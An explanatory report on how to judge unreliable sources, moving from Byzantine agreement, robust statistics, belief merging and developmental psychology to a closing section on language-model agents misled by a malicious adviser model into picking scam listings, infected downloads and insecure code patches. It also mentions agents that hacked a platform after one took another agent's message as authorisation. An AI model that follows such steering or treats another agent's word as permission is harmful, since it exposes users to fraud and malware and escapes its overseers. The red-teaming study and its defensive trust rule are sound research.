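5. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which breaks the first condition.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They cite a rigorous proof of the same conclusion. The result extends to larger groups. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of two of the six, which the result for three generals rules out.

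Four generals can withstand one traitor among them. The commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each loyal lieutenant then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order twice and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they reach the same decision.

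Tolerating more traitors takes more rounds of relaying messages. Four generals, one of them a traitor, exchange 9 messages, seven generals with two traitors exchange 156, and ten generals with three traitors exchange 3,609. Approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, requires just as many loyal generals.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the two-thirds requirement, so a method exists for any number of generals and traitors. The second lieutenant can no longer invent an order to retreat, because he can't produce one with a loyal commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, see that he is a traitor, and both use the same fallback.

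Signatures show who made a statement, but not whether it is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that their methods only ensure that all working processors use the same value from a faulty input device. That value may be meaningless, so an important input needs several devices. Similarly, if the mechanics sign their estimates, the partners can be sure of working from the same seven numbers, but the median is only safe if at least four mechanics are honest.

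### Estimates of many quantities at once

A report may contain more than one number. Suppose the buyer asks many mechanics to grade the wear on each of 400 parts of a car. Honest grades vary around the true ones with a standard deviation of 1, independently from part to part. One mechanic in ten is dishonest and grades every part exactly 1 above its true grade.

No single grade identifies a liar, because honest mechanics are often off by 1 too. His report as a whole doesn't look unusual either. The standard measure of its distance from the truth, the square root of the sum of the squared errors, is 20 for a liar and about 20 for an honest mechanic. But when she averages the reports, the honest mechanics' errors mostly cancel out, while the liars' errors don't because they are all in the same direction.

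If she takes the mean of each grade, every estimate is 0.1 too high and the total distance from the truth is 2. If she takes the median of each grade instead, every estimate is 0.14 too high and the distance is 2.8. For a fixed share of liars, the error from taking separate medians can grow with the square root of the number of quantities. Tukey's median, a centre that is close to the median in every direction, avoids this growth, but nobody knows a fast way to compute it exactly for many quantities.

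In 2016, two groups of computer scientists found the first methods that are both fast and accurate. One of the main techniques is filtering, which Diakonikolas and Kane describe:

1. Find the weighted sum of the grades that varies most from one report to another.
2. If it varies about as much as it would among honest reports, return the mean.
3. If it varies much more, remove or give less weight to the reports with extreme values of that sum, and start again.

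In the example, the filter would find that the plain total of the 400 grades varies far too much from mechanic to mechanic. An honest mechanic's total has a standard deviation of 20, while a liar's total is 400 too high. The buyer could have checked the total herself if she had thought of it, but the filter finds the right combination of grades without knowing in advance what the liars are trying to do.

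Filtering works because liars can't move the mean far without noticeably raising the variance. If a share *e* of the reports moves the mean by *D* in some direction, those reports must be, on average, *D*/*e* from the truth in that direction, which adds about *D*²/*e* to the variance. In the example, *e* is 0.1 and *D* is 2, so the dishonest reports add about 40 to a variance that should be 1. Liars who stay close enough to the honest reports to escape the filter do little damage. The remaining error depends on their share but not on the number of quantities. The filter may discard some honest reports, but it removes more dishonest ones.

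The method relies on knowing how honest reports vary. If a tenth of the mechanics had trained at the same college and learned to grade harshly, the filter would treat their honest reports as coordinated lies. Early versions were also hard to use on real data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a naive implementation of the original algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios, and develops a version that tolerates far more corruption in practice.

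### When most sources are dishonest

If half the mechanics lie, their reports can match exactly what honest mechanics would say about a car in much worse condition. The buyer then has two equally convincing groups of reports and can't tell which is honest. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) show in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that she can still get a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. They call this list-decodable learning, a framework that Balcan and others introduced in 2008.

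Suppose she asks twenty mechanics what the repair will cost. She is confident only that at least six are honest and that honest estimates differ by no more than 2. Six mechanics say between 10 and 12, six say between 49 and 51, five say between 98 and 100, and three name unrelated figures. Only two figures, about 11 and about 50, have the support of at least six mechanics, so one of them must be right. The liars can add a false candidate only if six of them agree on it, so twenty mechanics can produce at most three separate candidates.

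Charikar and colleagues developed an efficient method for the much harder problem of estimating many quantities at once, where such groups are difficult to find. If a share *a* of the reports is honest, with *a* at most one half, some answer on the list has an error of roughly the honest reports' standard deviation divided by √*a*, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is about two standard deviations when a quarter of the sources are honest and about ten when one in a hundred is.

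The buyer can then choose from the list using a few reports she knows to be reliable. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and say that about log *m* verified reports should be enough to pick the right answer out of *m*. One trusted quotation would settle whether the repair costs 11 or 50. Many doubtful sources and a few reliable ones can therefore be much more useful together than either group alone.

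Until recently, every known method had an error that no amount of data could remove. For quantities that follow a bell curve, the best answer on the list could still be about √log(1/*a*) standard deviations from the truth. Earlier work had shown that this was unavoidable for lists whose length grows only as a power of 1/*a*. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that a longer list can make the error as small as one likes. To bring it down to *E*, the list needs a length of about

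exp( *c* × log²(1/*a*) / *E*² )

where *c* is a constant. They also prove that no method can do with a list much shorter than this. The length doesn't depend on how many quantities the reports cover.

Halving the error makes the exponent four times larger, so a list of 10 candidates would grow to about 10,000. The buyer would also need about sixteen times as many trusted reports to choose from the list, while halving the error of a plain average of trusted reports takes only four times as many. The longer list is therefore worth using only when each report covers so many quantities that averaging alone would take far more trusted reports. For one repair bill, she should average the quotations she trusts. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm, but its running time is reasonable only if the honest share and the target error are not too small.

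### Quotas and unknown reliability

A receiver can't take the middle value of a group of belief sets, but can count how many reports fit each possible state. In quota merging, described by Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2009) in *Disjunctive Merging*, the receiver chooses a number *k* and keeps every state that fits at least *k* reports. Suppose three mechanics say that the gearbox is faulty and the clutch is sound, two say that the gearbox is sound and the clutch is worn, and two say only that the gearbox is faulty. Five reports fit a faulty gearbox and a sound clutch, and no other state fits more than two, so the receiver keeps only that state if *k* is three, four or five.

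| State of the car | Reports that fit it |
|---|---|
| Gearbox faulty, clutch sound | 5 |
| Gearbox faulty, clutch worn | 2 |
| Gearbox sound, clutch worn | 2 |
| Both sound | 0 |

If honest mechanics are always right and at most two of the seven are liars, at least five reports must fit the true state. A quota of five therefore can't exclude it, and the buyer concludes that the gearbox is faulty and the clutch is sound. If as many as five could be liars, she should lower the quota to two, which leaves three states, and she believes only that at least one of the two parts is bad. That belief is the logical equivalent of a list of candidates, and the method works even when most sources are dishonest. No state would meet a quota of six, so she could infer that more than one mechanic was wrong.

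Everaere and colleagues prove that quota merging is strategy-proof on all three measures they used for Marie's holiday. But their definition has an exception that a liar can use. If all the reports can be true together, the receiver believes all of them, whatever the quota. Suppose seven mechanics agree about the gearbox, and only one mentions the brakes, saying they are worn. The buyer must believe him about the brakes. If she is worried about lies, she should apply the quota in every case, which would leave her undecided about the brakes.

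Quotas also treat all sources as equally reliable. Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, argues that a receiver who knows nothing about her sources' reliability shouldn't assume that it is equal. In his example, two sources rate three states from 0 for the most plausible to 3 for the least. The receiver adds up the ratings and believes the state with the lowest total. Applied to two mechanics, it looks like this:

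| State of the car | First mechanic | Second mechanic | Total if they count equally | Total if the first counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox faulty | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Clutch worn | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Both sound | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If she gives the mechanics equal weight because she doesn't know how reliable they are, she concludes that the clutch is worn. If she knows that the first mechanic is twice as reliable, she can't decide between a worn clutch and a sound car. Liberatore finds it strange that she concludes more when she knows less. Learning something often makes people less certain, so that alone isn't a strong objection. A better objection is that she had no grounds for the equal weights that led to her conclusion.

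He proposes that she accept only what holds under every assignment of weights. Here the gearbox comes out as faulty if the second mechanic has more than twice the weight of the first, and the car comes out as sound if the first has more than twice the weight of the second. Each of the three states is the result under some weights, so she remains undecided among them.

A source gains nothing under this rule by repeating itself or getting others to repeat it, because the receiver already allows that one source may be more reliable than all the others combined. For the same reason, one liar can keep her in doubt forever. If six mechanics say that the gearbox is faulty and one says that it is sound, she can't believe either claim. Liberatore shows that enough repetition does win if she limits how much more reliable one source can be than another. For instance, if she is sure no mechanic deserves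 more than five times the weight of any other, the six outweigh the one.

### Truth discovery

Instead of assuming weights or allowing for all of them, the receiver can try to estimate them from the reports. Truth discovery is a family of methods from data mining that estimate the facts and the quality of the sources together. A simple version works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each question.
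2. Score each source by how often it agrees with those answers.
3. Vote again, giving more weight to sources with better scores.
4. Repeat the scoring and the voting until the answers stop changing.

Suppose five mechanics each examine the same ten cars. Three of them each agree with the majority on six cars, and the other two each agree with it on nine. The buyer can treat these records as likelihood ratios of 6/4 = 1.5 and 9/1 = 9. When the two disagree with the other three about a car, the two win by 9 × 9 = 81 to 1.5³ ≈ 3.4. If the mechanics are honest and make their mistakes independently, this weighting is better than a simple majority vote.

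Two sources who work together can make the method give her a false answer. Suppose three honest mechanics each make two mistakes, all on different cars among the first six. Two dishonest mechanics tell the truth about the first nine cars and give the same false report about the tenth. The majority is right about every car, including the tenth, where the vote is three to two. The honest mechanics therefore score 8 out of 10 and the liars 9 out of 10, so their ratios of right to wrong reports are 4 and 9. In the second vote on the tenth car, the true report gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the false one gets 9 × 9 = 81, so the false report wins. The next round of scoring increases the liars' advantage, because they now appear to have been right about all ten cars and the honest mechanics about only seven.

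If the buyer had known that the two liars were working together and counted them as one source, the true answer would have won by 64 to 9. Liars can also improve their scores by reporting on cars that nobody else has seen. If the two agree about ninety such cars, each has a record of 99 out of 100, though the buyer has only their word for those ninety.

The liars told the truth about nine of the ten cars, so if she checks one car at random, she has only a one in ten chance of catching them.

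### A known limit on the number of liars

Most of these methods require an upper limit on the number of liars in advance. The buyer uses this limit to decide how many estimates to trim or where to set a quota, and generals use it to decide how many rounds of messages to exchange. The median requires only the assumption that liars are in the minority. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) describes a method for estimating many quantities that doesn't require the share of corrupted reports in advance, though it still assumes that the share is small.

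It is usually safer for the buyer to overestimate the number of liars than to underestimate it. Guessing too high makes her answer less precise, but guessing too low can make it badly wrong, as when the dealer paid a third mechanic and the trimmed mean jumped from 11.3 to 41.

It is often unclear how to set the limit on the number of dishonest sources. Suppose each mechanic has a 20% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of seven are dishonest, enough to control the median, is about 3%. The chance that at least three are, too many for seven agents who need to agree through unsigned messages, is about 15%. With 21 mechanics, the chance of a dishonest majority falls to about 0.1%. But if the 20% is instead the chance that one dealer has paid every mechanic in town, asking more of them doesn't help, because the chance of a dishonest majority stays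 at 20%.

Within the limit, however, Diakonikolas and Kane's guarantees hold even if the adversary sees all the honest reports before he decides which to replace and what to put in their place. The buyer therefore doesn't have to keep her method secret or know what the liars want.

### Fake identities

A limit on the share of liars gives little protection if one liar can pose as many people, a tactic computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. Even unforgeable signatures don't guarantee that two signatures belong to different people.

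Suppose the buyer consults an online forum instead of visiting garages, and twenty honest members estimate the cost of the repair. Anyone who opens twenty-one accounts can set the median at any figure he likes. At £5 an account, this would cost £105, whereas bribing twenty-one mechanics at £2,000 each would cost £42,000. The problem is worse among computer programs, such as language-model agents, because someone who can run one copy can usually run many.

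The methods differ in how much harm fake identities can do. If the quota is a share of all reports, such as one half, enough fake sources can exclude the true state and make the receiver believe a false one. If the quota is fixed at five, fake sources can't exclude a state that fits five honest reports, but five of them can make the receiver consider any false state possible. They can therefore make her doubt the truth but not disbelieve it. Under Liberatore's rule, extra copies make no difference, but a liar needs only one account to create doubt.

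The usual defence is to count something that is expensive to multiply. The buyer could accept estimates only from garages with a trade licence, or from people who can prove they paid for the same repair. Bitcoin, the digital currency, gives weight to computing work, so opening more accounts doesn't give anyone more influence. Whether such a defence works depends on how much a liar stands to gain. A requirement that costs £500 to fake would probably protect one buyer's £1,100 repair, since a liar would need to fake it twenty-one times. It might not protect a website whose median estimate sets the price of thousands of repairs.

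## How do people decide whom to believe, and how well does it work?

When people ask a mechanic about a gearbox, few of them trim estimates or set quotas, but they don't believe everything they hear either. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, some that check the speaker and others that check what the speaker says.

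### Checks on the speaker and on the message

To decide whether to believe a speaker, a listener needs to know whether he is competent and whether he is benevolent, that is, intends to share what he knows with her. Both can vary with the topic and the situation. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, a woman is a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Matching trust to each case takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very fast. Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. Ratings of trustworthiness under the two conditions correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.69 for attractiveness and 0.52 for competence. These results show that the impressions are quick and stable, but not that they are accurate.

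A listener checking a message compares it with what she already believes. She can't compare it with everything she knows, but she doesn't have to search for relevant beliefs, because understanding the message brings some of them to mind. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. This brings to mind how long doctors train, and you notice the conflict. You then have to trust Lucy less or stop thinking that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores consistency. If neither option is clearly better, they have to deliberate.

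Sperber and colleagues also give an evolutionary argument that such checks must exist:

1. A listener gains from a conversation if she learns something true and useful. A speaker gains if the listener does or believes what he wants, whether or not what he said is true.
2. Their interests often differ, so a speaker will sometimes do better by lying.
3. If listeners could not protect themselves, listening could cost them more than it gave them, and they would have no reason to go on doing it.
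4. People nevertheless communicate constantly, so listeners must be able to judge whom to trust well enough for it to pay on average.

The argument for checking what others say applies more to lies than to errors. Other people are mistaken about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so a listener might do well to rely on their competence without checking it. Some other species also have simple protection against false information. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop responding to alarm calls from an individual that has given a series of false ones, though they may just be treating its calls as noise.

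The fourth step is open to question, because communication would also be worthwhile if speakers were mostly honest for reasons of their own. Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, uses research on lie detection and animal signalling to defend a more trusting view. Sperber and colleagues accept that most communication is honest, but they think this is partly because listeners are vigilant. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people don't worry about collisions only because everyone is watching where everyone else is going. The two views are hard to tell apart by observation, since both predict that most people tell the truth and most listeners believe them. The argument also leaves open how good the checks have to be. They could miss most lies and still make listening worthwhile, provided lies were rare or did little harm.

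### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues claimed in the early 1990s that people start by believing whatever they understand, and reject it only in a second step. In a typical experiment, they told participants that the task was to learn words of Hopi, a Native American language. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Sometimes the experimenters distracted them as this word appeared. If disbelieving is a separate step, a distraction should interrupt it, and people should go on believing the false sentence. As predicted, distracted participants tended to remember false sentences as true.

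Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star, so participants had no reason to care and little reason to remember it. If they had to guess later, they may reasonably have guessed that a sentence was true because somebody had asserted it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with sentences such as "Patrick is a good father", where learning that the sentence is false is informative about Patrick, and the automatic belief disappeared. So Gilbert's result may hold only for claims that don't matter to the listener, which would exclude most of what a buyer hears about a car she might buy.

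Even if this reply is right and people don't believe each sentence as soon as they understand it, they may still presume that speakers are honest until something makes them suspicious. The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory is one such view. Sperber and colleagues object that a listener could not notice the signs that should make her suspicious unless she were already paying some attention to the risk of deception. They suggest that whenever someone speaks, the listener works out what the message would mean for her if it were true and, at the same time, assesses whether to trust it.

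Sperber and colleagues accept that people may lean towards believing what they are told, and say that this would not be irrational. A defender of default trust can accept that listeners watch, with little effort, for signs that something is wrong. The two sides still disagree about how much people check when nothing seems wrong. Gilbert's method provides little evidence on that, because it tests people's memory for sentences they read while distracted.

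### Spotting a liar by his behaviour

People are poor at telling from a speaker's manner whether he is lying. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) reports, citing a 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, that both lay people and experts do remarkably badly at detecting lies from behaviour alone, even with people they know well. No simple sign, such as blushing or shifting eyes, reliably gives a liar away. Sperber and colleagues add that training helps little, and that adults have trouble even when the liars are three years old. A 2003 review by the US National Research Council found that polygraph tests also produced many false alarms and missed many lies, although William Marston, who developed an early lie detector based on blood pressure, had claimed an accuracy close to 100%.

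This may matter less than it seems to, because lies are fairly rare. American adults report telling fewer than two a day on average, though frequent liars may not report their lies accurately. Suppose that 5 of every 100 statements someone hears are lies, and that by watching speakers closely she catches 60% of the lies but also doubts 40% of the true statements. She will judge 60 of the 100 statements correctly, and 38 of the 41 she doubts will be true. If she believed everything, she would be right about 95.

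If half the statements are lies, however, she still judges about 60 in 100 correctly, while a listener who believes everything judges only 50 correctly. A listener who carries default trust from the first setting to the second will not be able to tell from people's manner that she has done so. The trusting listener's 95% accuracy in the first setting is also a little misleading, because she catches none of the five lies, and one lie about a gearbox may harm her more than dozens of needless doubts about what her friends had for lunch.

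So when people protect themselves successfully, they probably use other means. A listener can consider the speaker's record, the speaker's motives and the plausibility of the claim, and psychologists have tested all three.

### Children and informants who have been wrong

At 16 months, children react when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by the age of two they often try to correct statements they think are false. In the standard experiment on whom children choose to learn from, as Schuette et al. (2020) describe it, a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The two then disagree about something new to the child, and preschool children tend to accept the answer of the person who was right before.

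*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies containing 88 experiments with children aged three to six. Children favoured knowledgeable informants over ignorant ones, and informants with positive social characteristics over those with negative ones, with medium to large effects for both. When the two cues conflicted, children aged four to six preferred a knowledgeable informant with negative characteristics to a less knowledgeable one with positive characteristics, but three-year-olds did not. The older children had therefore begun to distinguish knowledge from niceness.

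In two experiments summarised on PhilArchive, most four-year-olds relied on an informant who had been accurate, but ignored what the informant said if it contradicted what they had seen for themselves.

Children who can choose the better of two informants may still be unable to protect themselves from one liar. In an experiment by Couillard and Woodward (1999), a woman pointed to one of two bowls before the child guessed which one hid a sticker. The experimenters told children that the woman was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they guessed wrong. She always pointed to the empty bowl. Three-year-olds did not learn to pick the bowl she had not pointed to, even though they played ten rounds and saw where the sticker had been after each one.

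To win, a child has to believe the opposite of what the woman conveys. This takes more than ignoring a report or preferring another source, as the buyer found with the mechanic. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, separated the abilities involved. Three-year-olds already preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one. Children did not understand that what a liar says is false until they were four. At about four, they also began to recognise lies by someone described as wanting to deceive them, and they got better at this over the next two years.

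Mascaro and Morin consider three explanations for why three-year-olds are so easy to fool:

- They know that they may be misled, but lack the self-control to act on it.
- They can't yet think about beliefs and statements as things that may be false.
- They have the abilities they need, but don't use them because they expect people to be truthful.

Two findings count against the first explanation. Heyman and colleagues looked for a link between self-control and vigilance in five studies and found no robust one, and three-year-olds can reject a confident adult's claim when it contradicts what they can see. Two others count against the second. Children of eighteen months already seem to expect that telling someone the truth will correct a false belief, and two-year-olds make jokes by calling things by the wrong names.

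Mascaro and Morin favour the third explanation. Three-year-olds are bad at deceiving as well as at spotting deception. Many of them announce where they are going to hide when they play hide-and-seek. In games where they could win by misdirecting an opponent, they tend to point to the right box, although they can easily point to the empty one if asked. After Carroll and colleagues let them practise misdirecting with a rotating arrow, they also did better when pointing by hand, which suggests that they had lacked the idea of misdirecting rather than the ability to do it. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, develop the same explanation, arguing that preschoolers miss deception because they take a trusting stance that supports verbal communication.

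How the liar communicates also makes a difference. In experiments reviewed in *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, three-year-olds kept believing an adult who misled them by pointing or speaking, but learned faster to look elsewhere when she put a marker or an arrow on the wrong container. They may be more suspicious of unfamiliar signals, or they may still trust the adult and conclude that her marker means "not here", learning a new sign but nothing about deceit. Who is speaking matters too. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that three- and four-year-olds trusted robots and voice assistants based on their past accuracy, but generally trusted people even if they had been wrong.

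Children begin to take a speaker's interests into account at around five, when they start to mistrust rivals in competitive games. They may not need to lie themselves to learn this, since *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* found mistrust without deception among children of the Hai||om, a people of Namibia.

### When an implausible message lowers trust

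Adults use what someone says as evidence of how reliable that person is, much as they should according to probabilistic models of source reliability. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports three sets of experiments. In the first set, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then imagined hearing it from a particular person and rated it again. Another 131 people rated how reliable the person was, before and after learning what he claimed. In one example, either a nurse or a drug addict said that the best remedy for a severe cough was either plenty to drink or valium. The second set repeated both tests with 79 new people each.

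| What changed | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, from a reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, from an unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in the source, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The last row matters most for deception but is the least certain. In the second set, the true change could have been anywhere from −0.64 to +0.22, so the data don't show that trust fell. The third experiment, with 416 people, tested the same thing without mentioning reliability. Participants read that the nurse had made an expected or an unexpected claim about coughs, and then that he said a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. They found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing if the first had been expected.

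Other participants saw only the second claim. Their ratings were almost the same as those of people who had first read something expected, and about half a point higher than those of people who had first read something unexpected, though the half-point difference was too uncertain to be conclusive. This pattern fits the idea that people start out trusting a source, so an expected claim does little to raise their trust, while an unexpected one lowers it.

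Belief in a claim fell after an unreliable source asserted it, perhaps because people treat some sources as anti-reliable, taking their word as evidence for the opposite. That would support Olsson's model over that of Bovens and Hartmann, in which the worst source is merely uninformative. But participants first rated the claim with no source attached, and may have given it some credit simply because researchers had printed it. When they learned that it came from a drug addict, they may have withdrawn that credit without treating him as anti-reliable. Collins and colleagues also chose several unreliable sources who had something to gain, such as an oven salesperson on commission praising an oven, so the results don't distinguish doubts about competence from doubts about motive.

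These findings are a problem for the Elaboration Likelihood Model, an influential theory of persuasion. It holds that people who don't care much about an issue judge a message by who is speaking, while those who do care judge it by its arguments. The participants had little at stake in cough remedies, yet they judged the speaker by his message and then judged his next message by their opinion of him.

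This is expectation-based learning, and it penalises honest people who report surprising news, as it did in the simulations by Hahn and colleagues. Participants in these experiments rated the unexpected claims 2.96 out of 10 on average in the first set and 4.31 in the second, so they did not think them certainly false. A liar can avoid the penalty by saying what he knows his listener expects.

### Three experts who agree

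In the Bovens–Hartmann model, the first person to report something improbable loses trust, then regains it as independent sources report the same thing. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) tested this on 100 people in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*. Participants read that the historical rate of UK stock market crashes was 5%, then estimated how likely a crash was within six months and how reliable economists were. Three economists then said, one after another, that they were completely certain of a crash. After each report, participants gave their estimates again, including the reliability of each economist who had spoken. In a second scenario, three biologists predicted growth in Norway's salmon population, which participants already expected.

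Trust in the first economist fell after his prediction and rose again as others agreed with him, although he said nothing more. By the end, participants trusted all three equally. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) reports the same fall and rise in two further experiments with 100 people each. So people reconsider an earlier speaker when later evidence bears on him, which many of the simpler formal methods can't do.

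Participants in the 2018 experiment then learned that all three experts had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. They gave estimates for two cases, one where the school was good and one where it had a reputation for sloppy teaching.

| | Market crash | Salmon growth |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before any report | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Belief after three reports | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Belief if all three went to a good school | 0.55 | 0.78 |
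| Belief if all three went to a bad school | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Trust before any report | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Trust after three reports | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Trust if all three went to a good school | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Trust if all three went to a bad school | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Learning that the experts had all trained at a bad school returned participants' belief in a crash almost to its starting level. Learning that the shared school was good also lowered belief somewhat, which makes sense because experts with the same training may share the same mistakes. In one of the 2020 experiments, participants learned about the shared school but not whether it was good or bad, and Madsen and colleagues report that participants revised their beliefs appropriately in that case too.

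These changes are in the direction the model predicts, but smaller. With the average starting figures of 0.29 and 0.64, the Bovens–Hartmann formulas imply that three independent reports of a crash should raise belief to at least 0.90, whatever an unreliable economist would tend to say. Participants reached only 0.65. They may have been too cautious, suspected that economists on the same programme were not independent, or doubted that anyone can be completely certain about the stock market, as the model's perfectly reliable source would have to be. Madsen and colleagues did not ask what participants thought an unreliable economist would say, so they tested the shape of the curve, not its exact values.

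The researchers also helped the participants by telling them outright, just after asking for their estimates, that the experts shared a school. Most people would take that as a hint that the fact mattered. The buyer whose two mechanics take money from the same dealer gets no such hint. These experiments show that people can allow for a hidden connection once they know about it, but not that they would suspect one on their own.

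### Arguments and true statements that mislead

A speaker who expects to be doubted can offer reasons. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning developed largely to let speakers convince wary listeners and to let listeners tell good arguments from bad. This would explain why people are much better at finding support for their own side than objections to it, a bias that is hard to explain if reasoning exists to help individuals reach the truth. The theory also supports Mercier's wider case that people are less gullible than is commonly thought, because a listener who can follow an argument does not need to trust the person who gives it. For example, a mechanic whom the buyer distrusts can still persuade her by draining the oil and showing her the broken gear teeth.

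Offering reasons can also persuade a listener who wouldn't accept a claim on trust. Sperber and colleagues describe a conversation in which Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does but expects Andy to disagree, so she says only that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can accept this on her word and conclude for himself that Steve has a girlfriend.

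Barbara is honest, but suppose she knew that Steve was going to New York to see his dentist. She could say the same words, and Andy would find nothing wrong when he checked them, because her statement is true, fits what he knows, and doesn't assert anything about a girlfriend. Comparing the remark with his own beliefs doesn't help, because he compares it only with the few beliefs it brings to mind, and she chose the remark. Mercier and Sperber's theory gives him a reason to be careful, since it predicts that anyone arguing for a conclusion will tend to produce only what supports it. But to act on that, he has to think about what she might have left out, and nothing in the remark prompts him to.

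The mechanic who found no fault but said he had seen a lot of these gearboxes fail was paltering in the same way, misleading the buyer with a true statement. She would learn more by asking him what he found in her gearbox and how many he has seen that didn't fail.

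## Do language-model agents discount bad advice from other agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses actions such as opening a web page, buying something or changing a piece of code. A car buyer could send one to compare listings, read the mechanic's report and haggle with the seller's agent. It would face the same problem she does, because much of what it read would come from people and programs with their own aims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of them took another's message as authorisation to go ahead, according to a passage of OpenAI's report quoted in *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026).

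### An adviser with a hidden aim

Robinson and colleagues tested six recent models on three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download of a video-game demo by following links between websites, some of which carry viruses (4 tasks)
- choosing the best of four listings for an item, one of them a scam (10 tasks)
- choosing which of four proposed changes to a program to accept, when only one properly repairs a security flaw (10 tasks)

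Another model, GPT-5, acted as the adviser. The researchers told it which choice was best and instructed it either to argue for that choice or to steer the agent away from it. Before each decision, it sent the agent a sentence or two of reasons, which the agent's instructions described only as a suggestion from an external adviser. In the sample messages about a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro, the helpful adviser warned that a $40,000 convertible was suspiciously far below market price. The malicious adviser recommended the same car as rust-free and half the price of the others.

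| Task | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online shopping | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Choosing code | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice cut the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Every model did worse with the malicious adviser on every kind of task. In the shopping tasks, the models chose the best listing slightly less often than if they had picked one of the four at random. Skill at a task gave little protection, since the correlation between success without an adviser and success with a malicious one was only 0.28, which could easily be due to chance.

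Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the proposed actions, from −1 for an action that defeats the purpose of the task to 1 for the best possible one. The models gave the malicious adviser's proposals an average of −0.47 and the helpful adviser's 0.54. They could usually recognise a bad proposal when asked to rate it, even though they had often followed such proposals during the task. The researchers attribute this to a naive trust in others, which they think may come from training that rewards models for satisfying users, but they did not test that explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 rated malicious proposals only slightly below zero on average (−0.17), so it probably rated some of them favourably.

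The task sets are small, so the figures for individual models are rough. Each of the four web tasks is worth 25 points of a model's score. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scored 75 points lower with the malicious adviser in web navigation and 10 points lower in the code tasks. The web instructions also described the task as a game, so the models may have treated the risks as less than real. The researchers added that framing because Grok 4.5 refused to continue without it. But the overall fall in scores is too large and consistent to blame on a few odd tasks. In a further test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, malicious advice lowered success by 20 points on average.

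### A trust rule for advisers

To protect the agent, Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness" that keeps the adviser's arguments away from the decision. It puts three questions to the model, each in a separate conversation:

1. Which action is the adviser recommending?
2. How good is that action, from −1 to 1? The model answers without seeing the adviser's message.
3. What would the model do by itself? Again, it doesn't see the message.

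The harness also keeps a figure for its trust in the adviser, λ, which runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. If the model rates the proposal at *v*, the harness takes (1 + *v*)/2 as the probability that a helpful adviser would make such a proposal and (1 − *v*)/2 as the probability that a malicious one would. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the adviser is helpful:

*p* = λ(1 + *v*) / ( λ(1 + *v*) + (1 − λ)(1 − *v*) )

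Trust moves only part of the way towards this figure:

new λ = λ + α × |*v*| × (*p* − λ)

The researchers set the step size α at 0.5. Suppose the adviser proposes an action that the model rates at −0.5. A helpful adviser would propose this with probability 0.25 and a malicious one with probability 0.75, so *p* is 0.25. Trust then moves a quarter (0.5 × 0.5) of the way from 0.5 to 0.25, to 0.4375.

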